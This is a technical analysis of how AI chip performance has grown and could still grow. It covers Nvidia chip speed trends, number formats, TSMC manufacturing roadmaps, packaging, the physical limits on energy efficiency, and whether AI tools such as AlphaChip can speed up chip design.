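| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |
| Price at release | 15% | 5.03 years |
| Power draw | 5% | 15 years |

Chips also became more expensive, so 16-bit speed per dollar grew by only 41% a year, or 50% if the chip can skip zeros. These rates are close to Genewein and colleagues' factor of 1.5 for compute per dollar. The price data are incomplete because Nvidia rarely publishes official prices and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore left about a third of the chips out of this calculation.

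The trend was steeper for the best chip of each year. Its price rose 23% a year, and its power draw rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

A substantial part of the growth in chip speed came from a single jump. Peak 16-bit speed rose about 6,400-fold between 2007 and 2025, or 63% a year. Chips before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits, so the comparison uses their 32-bit speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute roughly a factor of ten to 16-bit circuits and specialised matrix units, which Nvidia introduced in 2016 and 2017. Without that factor, growth would have been about 43% a year.

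Nvidia's own version of the trend, often called Huang's law after the company's chief executive, is much steeper at 138% a year. It compares 16-bit speed on an old chip with 4-bit speed on a new one.

### Smaller transistors, smaller numbers

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has published a breakdown of the gains. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), he compares the K20X chip of 2012 with the B200 of 2024. Peak speed for running AI models rose about 5,000-fold, which he attributes to five causes:

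| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 32 |
| Matrix units and other complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| Larger die area | 2 |

These factors multiply to 4,800. The manufacturing process contributed a factor of 3 over 12 years, which is less than 10% a year and about 13% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

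Process improvements used to matter far more. Until about 2005, a smaller transistor used proportionally less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*, each generation doubled the number of transistors and allowed the chip to run about 40% faster. Then current began to leak through the tiny transistors, and running chips any faster would have overheated them. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article for Nvidia, Merritt writes that engineers now have to invent something new for every chip.

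Dally's figure probably understates the contribution of manufacturing. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates that going from 16 nm to 5 nm cuts a circuit's power use by a factor of 3 but its area by a factor of more than 5. The extra transistors gave designers room for matrix units, so part of the factor of 12.5 also depended on the manufacturing process. Dally also works for a chip designer, which gives him some reason to emphasise design.

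The matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, save energy by doing more work per instruction. According to *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), fetching and decoding an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older process. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, a twentieth as much. The first Tensor Cores multiplied two 4×4 grids of numbers with one instruction, which takes 64 multiplications and additions. That arithmetic uses about 110 picojoules, but fetching and decoding still uses only 30, so the total energy per multiplication and addition falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2.

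Later matrix units were larger. According to *Acc-SpMM* (2025), Nvidia halved the number of matrix units in each block of its 2020 chips but made each unit four times as fast, which doubled the speed of the block. Most of the energy saving is a one-time gain, however, because once preparation takes only 30 of 140 picojoules, removing it would save just over a fifth of the energy.

Smaller number formats helped even more. Halving the bits per number lets the same memory and wiring carry twice as many numbers. The multipliers shrink by more than half. In Dally's figures, a 16-bit floating-point multiplier takes up about a fifth of the area of a 32-bit one and uses 30% of the energy. Designers can therefore fit twice as many multipliers into the same space and still supply them all with data, which is why halving the bits usually about doubles the speed.

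AI can tolerate less precise numbers because a neural network adds up so many of them that small errors in each matter little. But there are few bits left to remove. Nvidia has halved the format three times, from 32 bits to 4, and another three halvings would leave half a bit per number. Accuracy becomes a problem well before that. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, and Dally shows that rounding to a 4-bit whole number can cause an error of up to 33%.

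Better formats can delay the problem. Spacing the 16 values logarithmically, so that they are closer together near zero, cuts the largest error to 9%. Another method gives each small group of numbers its own scale. Dally expects a further tenfold gain in efficiency from better formats, more skipping of zeros and less movement of data. This is far less than the 64-fold gain he credits to formats and skipping zeros since 2012.

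Skipping zeros has limits too. Since 2020, Nvidia has made chips that let developers set at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a model to zero, and the chip skips them. This doubles peak speed, but only for models that still work well with half their numbers set to zero.

### From the A100 to the B300

Dally's breakdown covers 12 years. Comparing three chips from 2020 to 2025 shows the same causes at work in recent products.

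| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 7 nm | 5 nm family | 5 nm family |
| Dies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 312 | about 1,000 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit speed | 624 | about 2,000 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit floating-point speed | none | none | 14,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 2 | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| Power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,100 |

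A die is a single piece of silicon. Each of these dies is close to the largest a lithography machine can print in one go, so area per die barely changed.

The B300's 4-bit speed is about 22 times the A100's 8-bit speed. The step from the A100 to the H100 contributed a factor of 3.2, which the table below divides into transistors, clock speed and calculation per transistor, using Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' split. The extra transistors came from a better manufacturing process. The faster clock came partly from that process and partly from a 75% increase in power. Larger matrix units probably explain most of the remaining gain.

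The H100 and B300 use similar manufacturing processes. The B300 joins two dies, which doubles the speed, and the other changes add only about 12%. The B300 is also 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, whereas halving the bits normally doubles the speed. Nvidia appears to have made room for the extra 4-bit circuits by removing most of the 64-bit ones, which scientists use for precise simulations. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64-bit arithmetic.

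| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| More transistors in the same area | 1.5 | 13% |
| Faster clock | 1.4 | 11% |
| More calculation per transistor | 1.5 | 13% |
| Second die | 2 | 22% |
| Other changes from the H100 to the B300 | 1.1 | 4% |
| 4-bit numbers | 3.1 | 37% |

Even if the process gets all the credit for the faster clock, it supplied only about a quarter of the gain.

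The second die makes a chip twice as fast by using twice as much silicon, so a fab gets no more computing out of each wafer. The achievement is in the advanced packaging that joins the two dies, which is better manufacturing but doesn't relieve a shortage of wafers.

With precision held at 16 bits, the speed of each die rose 3.6-fold in five years, or about 29% a year. The lowest central estimates of algorithmic progress are higher, at 50 to 60% a year.

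Power and memory affect how useful a chip's peak speed is, though they don't raise it directly. The B300's 16-bit speed is 7.2 times the A100's, but it uses 2.75 times as much power, so its speed per watt is only 2.6 times as high. Its memory bandwidth is 3.9 times as high, so a job that spends all its time waiting for data would run only 3.9 times as fast, or 7.7 times if it could also switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

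Manufacturing deserves more credit for the gains in memory than for the other gains in AI chips. Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and the best bandwidth available on its data-centre chips more than doubled, from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second. Over the whole period, though, calculating speed grew about 32% a year faster than bandwidth.

### Beating new chips with old transistors

*Defying Moore* examines the contributions of better manufacturing processes and better chip designs separately, holding one fixed while the other improves.

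One estimate of the gain from newer manufacturing processes uses a formula that divides a job into three kinds of work. Suppose an AI job on a 12 nm chip takes 100 seconds, of which 64 go to calculation, 26 to moving data to and from memory, and 10 to small operations that are hard to speed up. Moving the design to 3 nm makes room for 6.7 times as many circuits, each about 2.2 times as fast, so calculation becomes 14.5 times faster and takes 4.4 seconds. The small operations speed up by a factor of about 2.6, to 3.9 seconds. The formula leaves the 26 seconds of data movement unchanged because chipmakers can upgrade memory separately from the process. The job now takes about 34 seconds, which is only 2.9 times faster. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm gives a speedup of 1.45 times.

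In tests on two real Nvidia chips, the formula's predictions were reasonably close, though usually a little high. The result depends on memory staying the same. A chipmaker that also improved memory would gain more from the smaller transistors.

Researchers designed a 12 nm chip called Galileo and simulated it on a standard set of AI tasks. One version had about the same peak speed as Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and a die 40% smaller, but it ran models 2.5 times as fast and trained them 2.2 times as fast because it kept its multipliers busier. Galileo leaves out features that AI doesn't need and sends data to each part of the chip before that part requests it.

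A larger version of Galileo also beat the 5 nm H100, but only by a factor of 1.4 at running models and 1.1 at training them. This version already filled the largest die that a lithography machine can print. It lost to the H100 at training BERT, the language model in the test set and the task most like training a modern chatbot. The H100 could switch automatically to 8-bit arithmetic for this task, and *Defying Moore* notes that Galileo could adopt the same feature.

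This simulation is good evidence that general-purpose chips waste a lot of computing power and that clever design can make up for an older manufacturing process, but weaker evidence that a 12 nm chip could replace the H100. Nobody has built Galileo, and a simulation leaves out many problems that real products have. The comparison used a 350-watt version of the H100. The 700-watt version has about a third more peak speed, which could easily erase a 10% lead in training. The tests also covered only single chips, while training a leading model takes many thousands working together.

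Better manufacturing processes still help. The same specialised design would be even faster at 5 nm. Once a company has removed the waste from its design, further gains would depend more on the process and memory.

### What the gains cost in research

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributed less and less to that progress.

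Davidson and colleagues estimate from the history of chips that each doubling of hardware research led to about five doublings of computing speed per dollar. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for software is much lower, at 1.2 doublings for each doubling of research.

The same numbers can support both claims, even though the claims sound contradictory. A quantity that doubles every two years doubles 20 times in 40 years, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 20 by 4.2 gives returns to research of about 4.8. This is very close to Davidson and colleagues' figure, even though Bloom and his co-authors measured transistors per chip rather than speed per dollar.

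Ideas get harder to find, but research still yields large gains. With returns of exactly 5, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/5</sup> times as much research as the last, or about 15% more. This small increase compounds to a factor of 16 after 20 doublings.

Which of these matters more depends on who does the research. A chip company with human researchers has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. If AI did all the work, the number of researchers could double with each doubling of chip performance, as in the software loop, and the next doubling would take 43% less time than the last. That is why Davidson and colleagues think the chip technology loop has about a 65% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 50% for software.

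Davidson and colleagues acknowledge two reasons why returns of 5 are too high for this purpose. The historical figure includes all spending on hardware research, such as laboratories and equipment, but AI would directly replace only the thinking. They also expect returns to fall as chips approach physical limits, but to stay above 1.

The historical average also mixes very different kinds of progress, since it includes the decades of Dennard scaling, when a smaller transistor was automatically faster and more efficient. Dally credits the manufacturing process with a factor of 3 since 2012, which is only about 1.6 doublings. If process research doubled over those 12 years, its returns were about 1.6 rather than 5, and lower if it more than doubled.

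Nvidia's design changes seem to have taken less effort for each gain. According to Merritt, Dally's research team has just over 300 people and helped to deliver a thousandfold gain in a decade, although many more engineers turned the team's ideas into products. But Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at their past rates, because lower precision and multiple dies may soon give diminishing returns. Chip progress would then rely more on manufacturing and materials, where each gain has recently taken far more work.

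## What materials and manufacturing can still add

TSMC expects its processor circuits to become 2.3 times as energy-efficient between N3P, a 3 nm process introduced in late 2024, and A12, due in 2029, according to Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*. That is about 18% a year, even counting gains from fitting designs to the process. Algorithms improve by at least 50% a year on most central estimates.

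The 18% comes from several technologies that each attack a different source of waste. A chip spends most of its energy charging and discharging its transistors and the wires between them. For the wires, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, use this formula:

**energy per operation = N × C × L × V<sup>2</sup>**

*N* is the number of wires the chip charges in each operation, and *L* is their average length. *C* is the wires' capacitance per unit length, meaning how much charge each unit of length holds at a given voltage, and *V* is the supply voltage. The number of wires depends mainly on the design. Manufacturing can shorten the wires, reduce their capacitance or lower the voltage. Voltage has the largest effect because it is squared in the formula, so lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would roughly halve the energy.

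### Transistors that leak less

The voltage on a transistor's gate controls whether current flows through a strip of silicon called the channel. A shorter channel gives the gate less control, and current leaks through even when the transistor is off. In the FinFET, the standard design of the 2010s, the gate covers three sides of the channel. A gate-all-around transistor has a gate on all four sides, which reduces leakage, as VnEconomy's *TSMC sẵn sàng sản xuất chip A16 từ cuối năm nay* (2026) explains. Designers can then use a lower voltage.

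TSMC's N2 process is its first with gate-all-around transistors. It brought in 8% of the company's sales in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3% in the second, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) describes the next steps, and International Business Times' *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process* (2026) describes one of them, A16.

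| Process | Volume production | Main change | Gain that TSMC claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | Late 2026 | Power from the back of the wafer | 8–10% faster or 15–20% less power than N2P, an improved N2; 8–10% denser |
| A14 | 2028 | Second generation of gate-all-around | 10–15% faster or 25–30% less power than N2; almost 20% denser |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 with everything printed 3% smaller | 6% less area than A14 |
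| A12 | 2029 | A14 with power from the back | No separate figure |

A14 may help AI chips more than the table suggests, because it also shrinks the fast memory on the processor itself. This memory had almost stopped shrinking. TSMC fitted only 6% more of it into the same area when moving from 5 nm to 3 nm, and 11% more with N2. Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC expects 28% more with A14. An AI processor with more memory of its own can access the memory beside it less often.

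After gate-all-around, chipmakers plan to stack transistors. Digital circuits pair n-type and p-type transistors, which normally sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other, so each pair takes up much less space and the wires are shorter. Imec expects CFETs to become viable at the "0.7 nm" node, and its plans extend to "0.3 nm" by 2038 (Shilov, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, 2026). IBM has shown a design below 1 nm but estimates that it is five years from production (TecnoAndroid, *TSMC A16 a 1,6 nm*, 2026). TSMC's announced processes use ordinary gate-all-around transistors up to 2029, so stacked ones are unlikely to affect AI before the 2030s.

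### Power from the back of the wafer

Chips have traditionally had all their wiring on the front, in more than a dozen layers. The wires that carry signals compete for space with the wires that deliver power. The voltage also drops as power travels down through the layers to the transistors, so the chip needs a higher supply voltage to compensate.

TSMC's A16 process moves the power wiring to the back of the chip. After making the transistors and signal wires, the fab flips the wafer over, thins the silicon and connects the power supply directly to the transistors from behind. This leaves more room for signal wires on the front. *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* (李, 2026) reports that TSMC tried to change the front as little as possible so that customers can reuse much of their existing design work.

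TSMC compared A16 with N2P on an Arm processor core and reported that A16 was faster and up to 10% denser (VLSI Symposium, 2026). There were no independent measurements as of August, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC, processo A16 a 1,6 nm pronto* (2026). Intel already sells laptop chips that combine gate-all-around transistors with power delivered from the back of the chip, so the basic idea works in mass production.

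AI processors are the first market for A16 because they draw so much current. But moving the power wiring to the back of the chip is a one-time improvement, and it makes design harder in some respects. For instance, the thinner silicon spreads heat less well.

### Finer printing

The width of the narrowest line a lithography machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its *numerical aperture*, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. ASML's newest machines, called High NA, use the same wavelength as its ordinary EUV machines but raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, so they can print lines about 40% narrower. For some layers, this lets a fab print in one exposure what would otherwise take several.

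Intel received the first commercial High NA machine in 2024. In July 2026 it began shipping laptop processors with some layers made on these machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel can print the same layers on ordinary EUV machines with equal yields, so these chips aren't denser. For now, Intel gains practice and some extra capacity. By September it had put more than a million wafers through the machines, counting early testing and research.

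The machine costs about $380 million, according to *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026). TSMC plans to wait until 2030. Its chief executive said in October that the technology would be mature by then and the cost suitable for mass production, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

High NA also can't print a large AI chip in one exposure. Its optics cover about 430 square millimetres of the wafer at a time, half the usual area, while an H100 measures 814 square millimetres. A designer can split the processor into smaller dies, or a fab can join two exposures along a seam, which Intel calls stitching. The industry is also preparing masks twice as long to restore the full area, and TSMC plans to introduce them in 2031.

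### New metals and atom-thin channels

Narrow copper wires have more resistance than their width alone would suggest. Electrons scatter off the sides, and the lining that keeps copper from seeping into the surrounding insulator takes up space inside the wire. Chipmakers are therefore interested in ruthenium and molybdenum.

Metals with lower resistance let signals arrive sooner and waste less voltage. But resistance doesn't appear in the energy formula above, because charging a wire takes the same energy whether it charges quickly or slowly. To save that energy directly, chipmakers need insulators that lower the capacitance between wires. Ho and colleagues found that capacitance per unit length had stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Replacing the insulator could reduce it by a factor of about 4 at most, and the best insulators are often too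 brittle to survive manufacturing.

A more radical change would replace the silicon in the channel. The gate can control a very short channel only if the channel is very thin, but silicon conducts badly when it is only a few nanometres thick. Molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide, known as two-dimensional (2D) materials, naturally form sheets about three atoms thick that still conduct.

In June 2026, imec, ASML and TSMC reported making both n-type and p-type transistors from 2D materials on a standard 300 mm wafer. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that the transistors were 50 nm apart, with 28 nm gates printed by EUV lithography, and that 94% of them worked. The most impressive part is that the companies used ordinary production machines, since earlier demonstrations often relied on hand-picked flakes. The spacing does not yet improve on silicon, because 3 nm silicon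 chips already have gates about 48 nm apart.

The materials around the channel also cause problems. Attaching metal to a sheet three atoms thick can easily damage it. Intel and imec showed a way to etch openings for the contacts without damaging the sheet, according to Killian's *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool* (2025). The insulator under the gate can also trap charge where it meets the channel, which makes the transistor switch unpredictably. In a November 2026 paper in *Nature*, researchers addressed this by laying a single crystal of titanium dioxide on top of the 2D material. They built small stacked circuits that used less than a trillionth of a watt while idle, but these are still research devices, according to Kiến Thức's *Vật liệu bán dẫn hai chiều dùng cho transistor xếp chồng* (2026).

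### Stacked chips and optical links

Packaging may contribute more over the next few years than any new transistor, because moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while sending a single bit off the chip takes 1 to 10. Moving a 16-bit number to another chip can therefore use as much energy as 100 to 1,000 calculations.

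High-bandwidth memory reduces the energy needed to move data by using many short wires, including vertical ones that run through the stacked chips. The HBM4 standard, published in 2025, has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as HBM3.

TSMC is also making the packages larger. It measures them in *reticles*. One reticle is the largest area that an ordinary EUV machine can print at once, about 860 square millimetres. TSMC now produces packages of about 5 reticles and is developing versions of 9 and 14. The largest would cover about 120 square centimetres, a sixth of a whole wafer.

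Processors can also be stacked. TSMC is preparing copper connections 4.5 micrometres apart for A14 chips, according to IT之家's *台积电将于 IEDM 2026 首次公开 A14 工艺细节* (2026). A square grid with that spacing has about 49,000 connections per square millimetre. TSMC plans to stack pairs of A14 chips from 2029.

TSMC projects that larger packages and stacking will allow 87 times as much computing capacity and 34 times as much HBM bandwidth within five years, according to Hardwareluxx's *TSMC Europe OIP 2026* (2026). Computing capacity would grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, and bandwidth would double every year. The bandwidth of Nvidia's chips has historically grown by 23% a year, or less than threefold over five years.

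These projections seem to describe a single package, and a package with several times as much silicon also needs several times as many wafers. Going from 5.5 to 14 reticles accounts for a factor of only 2.5, so most of the 87-fold gain must come from other sources, including better chips and more layers of them. Heat will be a problem because the lower processor in a stack has to lose much of its heat through the upper one. The 87 can reasonably be treated as a sales target for the package, and the 2.3 as a better guide to how much manufacturing will improve performance per joule.

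Optical links help processors communicate over longer distances. Electrical signals fade in copper cables, and faster at higher data rates, whereas light can cross a data centre in a glass fibre with almost no loss. TSMC's COUPE technology puts the device that converts between electricity and light inside the chip package, so the electrical signal travels only millimetres. C.C. Wei said in July that production had started and that he expected COUPE to become "fairly important" in the next few years. TSMC didn't say how much it would add. Thousands of processors training one model would spend less time waiting for each other, although optical links don't raise a processor's peak speed.

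### Why new materials take so long

A 94% success rate is excellent in a laboratory but far too low for a processor. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so nearly 5 billion of them would not work. Chipmakers can switch off a faulty section of a chip and sell the rest, but this only helps if failures are billions of times rarer.

Large chips are especially vulnerable. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of chips without any is:

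**yield = e<sup>−(chip area × defects per unit area)</sup>**

With one defect in every 10 square centimetres, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 90%, but a chip as large as the H100 has a yield of 44%. If a new material causes five times as many defects, the phone chip's yield falls to 61% and the large chip's to less than 2%. A material could therefore be good enough for phones years before it is good enough for large AI processors.

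A new material must also be compatible with the other materials and steps in the fab. Finished wiring tolerates only about 400°C, so later steps must stay below that, which is a problem for materials that form good crystals only at higher temperatures. Some materials also contaminate others. When chipmakers switched from aluminium to copper wiring in the late 1990s, they had to keep the copper away from the machines that make transistors, because stray copper atoms ruin silicon. In SemiWiki's *Podcast EP346*, Ganesh Panaman of EMD Electronics, the American electronics business of Merck, names the growing number of process steps and poor yield among the main obstacles to moving from laboratory to fab.

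The insulator under the transistor's gate is a good past example. For decades it was silicon dioxide, which grows readily on silicon. The gate controls the channel through an electric field, and a thinner insulator gives it better control. By the early 2000s the layer was about 1.2 nm thick, only a few atoms, and electrons were leaking through it.

In principle, the solution was an insulator with a higher dielectric constant, written κ. The gate's control depends on κ divided by the insulator's thickness. Silicon dioxide has a κ of about 4 and hafnium oxide about 20, so a layer of hafnium oxide can be about five times as thick and give the same control. Researchers were seriously looking for such "high-k" materials by the mid-1990s.

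Hafnium oxide worked badly with the silicon gates that everyone used. It slowed the electrons in the channel and shifted the voltage at which the transistor switched on. Intel solved this by changing the gate to metal, which required one metal for n-type transistors and another for p-type. Those metals couldn't withstand the hottest step in the process, so Intel built a temporary gate, heated the wafer, and then replaced the temporary gate with a metal one. Intel announced working transistors in 2003 and started selling chips with them in 2007, and TSMC followed in 2011.

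A material that the whole industry urgently needed took over ten years to go from serious research to the first product, and another four to reach the largest contract chipmaker. Replacing one layer required replacing the layer above it and rearranging the process around both. The 2D materials have similar trouble with their gate insulators, and they also need new contacts.

Wei says that even without an exotic material, developing a process such as A14, building the capacity and increasing production takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". Samsung's schedule suggests he is right. In 2022 it planned to mass-produce 1.4 nm chips in 2027, but it has since postponed them to 2029. Anything that manufacturing adds to AI before 2030 is therefore already in development, or very close to it.

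### How much better silicon can get

Ho and colleagues estimate how far the energy efficiency of CMOS could eventually go. CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, uses pairs of n-type and p-type transistors. They consider 4-bit operations, the cheapest useful kind, and add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires. For each quantity, they choose a range from what looks very optimistic to what looks fairly safe:

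| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules |
| Transistors switched, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance of a metre of wire | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> farads |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

At the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> joules per operation, which would allow about 10<sup>16</sup> operations per joule. Sampling from the full ranges gives a lower central estimate of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup>, because whichever of the two uses more energy in a given sample accounts for most of the total. After adjusting for precision, this is 207 times as efficient as the H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of 5 in either direction, so the room for improvement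 could easily be as little as 40 times or as much as 1,000.

Under the wire formula, the gain would have to come from lower voltage, shorter wires and lower capacitance. Today's wires run at about 0.7 volts and average around 240 nm in length per transistor. Moving to the middle of the ranges would save a factor of 8 from voltage, 5 from length and 3 from capacitance, or roughly 130 in total. Gate-all-around transistors and power delivery from the back of the chip help lower voltage, and stacking helps shorten wires. No technique now in production reduces capacitance much.

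Chipmakers have expected far less. The industry's 2022 roadmap, which is the source for the cautious end of several ranges, projected that by 2037 the voltage would fall only to 0.6 volts, wires would be about a fifth shorter and capacitance per unit length would stay the same. Together these changes would reduce the energy of each wire by a factor of 1.7 in 15 years. Designers would have to find the rest of the savings, mostly by charging fewer wires per calculation.

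Nvidia has since used up a little of that factor of 207. The B300 does about 1.4 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, which leaves a factor of about 145. Measured with the B300's 4-bit operations, the remaining factor is about 370. The two figures differ because the study assumes that going from 16 bits to 4 allows 16 times as many operations per joule, while the B300 gets only about 6 times as many.

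From the A100 to the B300, the efficiency of AI chips grew about 21% a year. At that pace, a 145-fold gain would take 26 years, so CMOS has enough room to keep improving into the 2050s. The slow pace is a better reason than the eventual limit to doubt that chips will take over from algorithms.

The price of computing could also fall further than its energy use. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use roughly $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips were free, computing would be 11 times cheaper even without any gain in energy efficiency. With the full 207-fold efficiency gain as well, it would be over 2,000 times cheaper, and any further fall would require cheaper electricity.

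### Landauer's limit

Forethought gets from a factor of 200 to a factor of several million by turning to a law of physics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

**minimum heat = *k* × *T* × ln 2**

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so one joule allows at most about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10<sup>13</sup>, which leaves a gap of a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 factors of ten.

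(The comparison is slightly generous to today's chips. The B300 reaches 10<sup>13</sup> only with 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers it does about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, and the gap is closer to 7 million.)

The first factor of 200 is an engineering estimate. It assumes transistors and wires similar to today's, so critics can dispute its details, for example by arguing that a voltage of 0.1 is unrealistic or that a multiplier needs more transistors. The remaining factor of roughly 10,000 rests only on Landauer's limit, with no device design to support it. The limit rules out some machines but doesn't show that anyone can build the ones it permits.

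There is also reason to doubt that ordinary switches could get close to Landauer's minimum. Heat makes electrons jostle, and in a simple model it flips a switch with probability e<sup>−E/kT</sup>, where *E* is the energy holding the switch in place. At Landauer's minimum this probability is one half, so the switch's state is random. In the middle of Ho and colleagues' range, *E* is about 42 times *kT*, and the probability is below one in a quintillion. But a chip like the H100 performs over ten quintillion switches a second, so it would still make several errors every second. CMOS can't use much less energy per switch without extensive error correction.

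Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve about a million-fold, or six factors of ten. Only a little over two of those six come from the kind of chip that anyone knows how to make, so the estimate rests mostly on its less certain part.

### Other kinds of computing

Exceeding the CMOS estimate would take a different kind of machine. Ho and colleagues exclude analogue, optical and reversible computing, and designs that calculate inside the memory. They also exclude engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, so it isn't clear whether atom-thin channels would count towards the 207 or add to it.

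*Analogue* chips represent numbers as voltages or currents. Passing a current through a resistor performs a multiplication, and joining two wires adds their currents, so one grid of memory cells can do thousands of multiplications at once without moving the data. Noise limits precision, though AI works fairly well with imprecise arithmetic. But the rest of the computer is digital, and converting the signals back and forth can use up much of the energy saved.

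*Photonic* chips do similar arithmetic with light. They are fast, and the light loses little energy as it travels, but they have the same conversion problem, and optical parts are far larger than transistors. Light is already useful for carrying data between chips, where size matters less.

*Reversible* computing is the only one of the three that could get around Landauer's limit, which applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, and it charges its wires slowly to recover most of the energy. Running such circuits ten times slower cuts the energy lost per operation roughly tenfold, but the buyer then needs ten times as many chips for the same work. At H100 prices, that means spending another $270,000 on hardware to save $2,700 of electricity. Reversible computing makes economic sense only if chips become very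 cheap compared with power.

None of these has displaced silicon, despite decades of research. One reason, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued, is that a newcomer has no sales to pay for catching up. Another is that, for most of that time, silicon improved so fast that a rival needing ten years to mature had to beat chips several doublings better than those available when it started. If manufacturing now adds only 18% a year, a rival with a real tenfold advantage would keep some of it for 14 years, about as long as high-k insulators took to get from the laboratory to TSMC.

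## Whether AI can speed up chip and materials research

TSMC takes five to seven years to bring a new process into volume production, and a new material can take twice as long. If AI shortened those times enough, better chips could replace better algorithms as the main source of AI progress without that progress slowing down. AI already does some chip research tasks much faster than people, but that doesn't mean the finished chip arrives much sooner.

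### Arranging the parts of a chip

The longest-running example is AlphaChip, which Google introduced in 2020. It does *macro placement*, which means deciding where to put a chip's large blocks so that the wires between them are short and uncrowded. AlphaChip starts with an empty grid and places one block at a time. Once all the blocks are placed, it receives a score based on wire length and crowding, and over many attempts it learns to produce layouts that score well. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, it produces a layout in hours, compared with weeks or months of human effort.

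Google uses AlphaChip's layouts in its AI chips, called TPUs. In the TPU v5e, AlphaChip placed 10 blocks with 3.2% less wire than human experts used, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. In the later Trillium chip, it placed 25 blocks with 6.2% less wire, which would save about 6% of the wiring energy in those blocks.

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) disputes that AlphaChip beats older methods. Three of AlphaChip's creators, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, responded to the first version of the paper's tests in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected that the critics had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, and stopped some training runs too early. They also objected that the critics had tested on 45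 nm and 12 nm designs, while Google works at 7 nm and below.

Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test inside Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. The tools' licences forbid public comparisons, so outsiders can't check these results.

Cheng and colleagues dealt with most of the complaints in a peer-reviewed update in late 2025. They used Google's own pre-trained version, about ten times as many data-collecting processes as before, twice the recommended amount of training, and some 7 nm designs. One of these was a small processor core, the only 7 nm test design that Google has released:

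| Method | Estimated wire length | AlphaChip's score (lower is better) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.94 m | 0.76 | 55 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.80 m | 0.75 | 11 hours |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 0.75 m | 0.95 | about 1 minute |
| Human experts | 0.93 m | 1.13 | under 12 hours |

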